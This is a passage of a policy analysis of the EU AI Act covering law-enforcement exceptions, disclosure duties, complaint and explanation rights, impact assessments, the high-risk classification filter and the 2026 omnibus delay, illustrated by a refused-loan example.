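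The Commission and the national authorities referred to in Article 74(8) can see the non-public section of the register, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*, which reproduces the current text. Lazaro Cabrera was wrong to write that only the Commission can. The national authorities are the market surveillance authorities for police and border systems, a role that a country can give to its data protection authority. The mistake affects her conclusion that the Commission has a "unique and crucial" role in oversight because of its exclusive access, since national regulators also have access and are closer to the police forces concerned. But her criticism of the lack of public oversight still holds, because journalists, campaigners and defence lawyers cannot see the entries.

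The register may contain little for some time. The AI omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including policing and migration, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Statewatch reports that the EU's own large migration and police databases are exempt from the Act until 2030, while eu-LISA, the agency that runs them, is building tools to profile travellers with algorithms.

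The Act also gives police and border authorities exceptions to other safeguards. Normally, two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if the check would be disproportionate. Deployers must also warn providers and regulators about risks they discover, but police do not have to include sensitive operational data. There is a fairly strong case for protecting this data, since a warning about a faulty system could expose a live investigation, but waiving the second check is harder to justify given the risk of arresting the wrong person.

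### When police do not have to disclose AI

Article 50 requires organisations to tell people about certain uses of AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. Each of its main duties has an exception for fighting crime (European Commission, *Article 50*).

| Duty | Exception for systems or uses that the law permits | Safeguards required for the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | To detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, unless the public uses the system to report crime | Yes |
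| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | To detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | No |
| Tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use | To detect, prevent or investigate crime | Yes |
| Disclose deepfakes | To detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | No |

Some secrecy is unavoidable in police work. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, gives the example of an AI undercover agent. Such an agent would be useless if it had to disclose that it was a chatbot. The summary also explains that "authorised by law" can refer to EU or national law, so governments can create the legal basis themselves.

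Lazaro Cabrera objected that the Act does not define the "appropriate safeguards" for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Her objection applies even more strongly to deepfakes, for which Article 50 requires no safeguards. Under Article 50, police could send a suspect a fake voice message from an accomplice without disclosing that AI had produced it, if national law allowed it. Other laws on evidence and fair trials might still stop them.

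Border and migration authorities have less freedom under Article 50 than the police, because its exceptions concern criminal offences. If an asylum office uses an AI "lie-detector" only to judge whether an applicant's story is credible, it has to tell the applicant.

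## Rights and remedies for people affected by AI systems

CDT Europe objected to a law built on risk categories partly because companies would owe their duties to a regulator, and people whom an AI system treated unfairly might have no claim of their own. The Commission's draft had this problem, as it offered them no remedy.

Parliament's text went much further, as Ceraulo and Reis reported. It let people complain to a national authority and challenge that authority's decision in court. Its right to an explanation covered decisions that affected people's health, safety, fundamental rights or socio-economic well-being. CDT Europe urged the Council to expand its weaker proposal on complaints into a mechanism for anyone whose rights an AI system had infringed, and to accept the penalties that Parliament wanted.

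The final Act has a complaint procedure, a right to an explanation and fines. It lacks Parliament's right to take the regulator to court.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because an AI system has given her a low credit score. Annex III lists credit scoring, which involves profiling, so the system is always high-risk. The bank must tell her that it uses such a system.

Under Article 86, she can then ask the bank, as the deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The negotiators dropped socio-economic well-being from Parliament's list, so losing the money may not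 be enough. But she could say that she suspects discrimination, because the test is based on her own view of the harm.

The bank might answer that the score decided the matter and that two missed payments had lowered it. That explanation helps if one of those payments was somebody else's, but much less if the fault lies in the system itself. Simona Demkova, a legal scholar at Leiden University, gives a border example in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*. An officer refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's screening system for visa-free travellers. He could probably satisfy Article 86 by replying that he ran the search and checked the result by hand, although he has no idea whether the result came from discriminatory profiling. Only the provider might know that, and Article 86 does not mention the provider. Demkova wants the article to be read as requiring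 deployers to consult providers.

A bank that buys its scoring software is in a similar position, though not quite as helpless as Demkova suggests, because Article 13 of the Act requires providers to give deployers instructions, including, where applicable, information that helps explain the system's output. If a bank instead buys only the score, from a credit bureau that runs the system, the bank could argue that it is not the deployer, and the bureau could argue that it did not take the decision.

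The woman can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can people and organisations that the system has not affected. But the complaint must concern an infringement of the Act, and refusing a loan unfairly is not in itself an infringement. She would need grounds to think, for example, that the provider had failed to check its training data, which is hard to know from outside.

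Under Article 85 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its monitoring work and handle them under its own procedures (ai-act-law.eu). CDT Europe's Lazaro Cabrera and Maier objected in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (March 2026) that the authority does not have to investigate or even reply, and that the Act provides no judicial oversight. National administrative law may offer a way to challenge an authority that does nothing, since Article 85 leaves other remedies intact. Even a diligent authority could only act against the AI system and fine the companies. The Act does not empower it, for example, to make a bank reconsider a loan application or compensate the applicant.

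The AI omnibus left both articles unchanged, but it shows that lawmakers could have set a deadline for complaints. It put the AI Office, a Commission department, in charge of certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national regulator asks the office to look into one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The European Parliament and Council also let the office act on a complaint under Article 85, but did not require it to answer the person who complained.

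### Do other laws fill the gap?

In *Recital 170* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, the lawmakers answered that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm.

They were largely right in the case of the woman who was refused a loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over important decisions that are fully automated. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so these rights can apply to the credit bureau as well as the lender. In February 2025 the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims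 this information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will probably govern many loan refusals. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this makes the added value of Article 86 questionable, but the article is still useful. Article 86 should matter most when a person makes the decision and the score is only one of several considerations, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may then not apply.

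Lazaro Cabrera and Maier conclude from CDT Europe's research on redress under other EU laws that the lawmakers' assumption was "misguided". They value the GDPR because it lets people take action against both companies and regulators. However, when several firms have built, trained and run a system, it can be hard to establish which is responsible under data protection law.

Their argument is most convincing on discrimination. Under EU equality law, if the woman established a preliminary case of discrimination, the bank would have to prove that it did not discriminate. But to establish that case, she would probably need to know how the system had scored other people, and she has only her own refusal letter. Consumer organisations can bring collective cases, including under the AI Act, but Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that these are expensive and hard to fund.

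The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. According to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, the proposal served to justify the AI Act's short chapter on remedies. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. It would have let potential claimants obtain evidence before deciding whether to sue. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which remains, a court can order disclosure only after a case has begun, so claimants have to risk the costs first. That directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

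Lazaro Cabrera and Maier want a reversed burden of proof in AI cases, stronger collective actions and properly staffed regulators. A general reversal would be a large step, since a bank would have to defend even refusals that were justified. Access to evidence before a lawsuit, as the withdrawn directive had offered, seems a more modest way to address the same problem.

### Impact assessments

Remedies come after the harm. CDT Europe also wanted deployers to catch problems beforehand, through fundamental rights impact assessments.

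Parliament's version of the impact assessment applied to every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private. According to Ceraulo and Reis, deployers would have had to identify the people likely to be affected, assess the impact on their rights, particularly for marginalised groups, and draft a plan to reduce the risks. They would also have had to give equality bodies, consumer protection agencies and other representatives six weeks to comment. The Council's own text had no such duty, but by July 2023 the Council was showing some willingness to accept one. According to Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators to ensure the AI Act upholds the rule of law*, the September 2023 open letter that CDT Europe signed called for assessments of all high-risk systems.

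The opposing argument was about the burden on deployers. *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) asked whether the assessment would be one of their heaviest responsibilities, and noted that it came on top of existing impact assessments. The GDPR already requires companies that process personal data in risky ways to write an impact assessment, and much of the content would be the same.

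The compromise in Article 27 covers fewer deployers and dropped the six-week consultation. The duty falls on:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- anyone using AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance

A bank that scores loan applicants therefore needs an assessment, but an ordinary company that uses AI to rank job applicants does not. This distinction is odd, because being turned down for a job can hurt someone at least as much as being refused a loan.

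Article 27 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the fundamental rights impact assessment to describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Someone refused a loan by a private lender will probably never see them, because only public bodies have to publish a summary in the EU database.

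Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan pointed out in March 2024 that a deployer can go ahead with a system even if the fundamental rights impact assessment has a poor result. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment, and the Act contains no explicit power to halt a system because it "failed". They are right, but the assessment still has some use. Under Article 79, which their paper also describes, a regulator can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that poses an unreasonable risk to fundamental rights. A bank that reports a serious risk of discrimination gives the regulator a reason to investigate. The bank knows this when it writes the assessment, however, so it has an incentive to understate the risk, and it does not have to consult anyone outside the bank.

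The omnibus kept the duty but lightened it. Deployers may now refer to their GDPR assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers the same ground. This addresses the complaint about duplication without removing any required content. The AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire. The European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* reports that ECNL warned after the December 2023 deal that assessments would mean little without clear criteria. Their value therefore depends a good deal on the questions in the template.

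### Who decides what is high-risk

Most of these protections apply only to high-risk systems, so the test for high risk is crucial. A system must first meet the Act's definition of AI, where CDT Europe had feared loopholes. The final definition covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and probably excludes a credit scorecard whose rules bank employees wrote entirely by hand.

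The Commission proposed treating every listed use as high-risk, and Parliament and the Council proposed different exceptions. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted providers to judge whether their system posed a significant risk. Providers who thought it did not would have to notify an authority, which would have three months to respond.

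There is a decent case for some kind of filter, because employers and schools use a great deal of harmless software. Without one, a program that finds duplicate job applications could face the same paperwork as one that decides who gets an interview. Some critics think the burden is too heavy even with the filter. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complains of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

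Civil society groups saw the filter as a concession to industry. Access Now's *Joint statement*, published in September 2023, blamed the filter on lobbying by large technology companies and called for the Commission's original test to be restored. The signatories, of whom Amnesty International (2023) lists 118, objected that companies would decide whether the law applied to them. They predicted that countries would interpret the test differently, that regulators would lack the staff to check companies' judgements, and that honest developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones. CDT Europe did not sign the statement, but in the same month it signed an open letter that also demanded that developers not be able to exempt themselves.

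The final Article 6(3) lets a provider declare a listed system not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
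- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Profiling systems, such as credit scoring, cannot use this exit.

According to the European AI Fund, CDT Europe proposed in December 2023 that an impact assessment should serve as proof that a system was not high-risk. This would have required companies to show that their systems were safe. But under the final Act, deployers carry out the assessments, while providers classify their systems before selling them, when there may be no deployer yet. Providers would therefore have had to write the assessments themselves, and someone would have had to check them. The maker of a program that finds duplicates, for example, would have had to do much of the work that the high-risk filter was meant to spare it.

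Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan wrote in March 2024 that "all" a provider must do is document its assessment and hand it over on request. This correctly describes the documentation duty in Article 6(4), which their paper cites by its draft number, 6(2b), but it leaves out registration. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register itself and the system in the EU database before putting the system on the market, and the entry is public unless the system is for police, migration or border work. A journalist or a competitor can therefore see that a company has claimed the exception and alert the regulator, which can investigate under Article 80 and order the company to comply. Registration is much weaker than Parliament's three-month review, because nobody has to look at the entry, but it allows considerably more scrutiny than documentation alone.

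The Commission tried to abolish this registration duty in the omnibus. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* called that one of the worst proposals in the package and welcomed its defeat. In its entry, the provider must still name the condition it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* that this would weaken public oversight. The reasons were the most useful part of the entry, because an outsider could have compared them with what the system does.

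### The omnibus and the delay

Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027 and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

The official reason for the delay was that companies could not yet know how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems. They had published only one standard by October 2026. Many national authorities were also late. Raposo thinks the demands are excessive and that the delay only postponed them.

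Lazaro Cabrera and Maier had argued in March for the high-risk rules to apply promptly and for a stronger chapter on remedies. They also opposed extending simplified compliance to more companies and reducing the information in database entries. They lost on all of these points. The omnibus does include one change that could help people like the refused applicant. It lets deployers, including banks, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a bank may find it hard to tell whether its system discriminates.

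CDT Europe does not appear to have published a separate verdict on the adopted text. An announcement by Liberties, which accused lawmakers of weakening digital rights, names CDT among the organisers of a civil society event in Brussels on 23 June, a week after Parliament's vote.

The omnibus did not postpone the rights to complain and to an explanation, which have both applied since 2 August 2026. People can already complain about a banned practice, for example. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank could reasonably argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

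Under Article 111, the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. The omnibus specifies that the exception covers a whole model, so a provider that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those used by private banks have no such deadline. A bank could buy an exempt scoring system in 2029 and use it to refuse a loan, and the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR.
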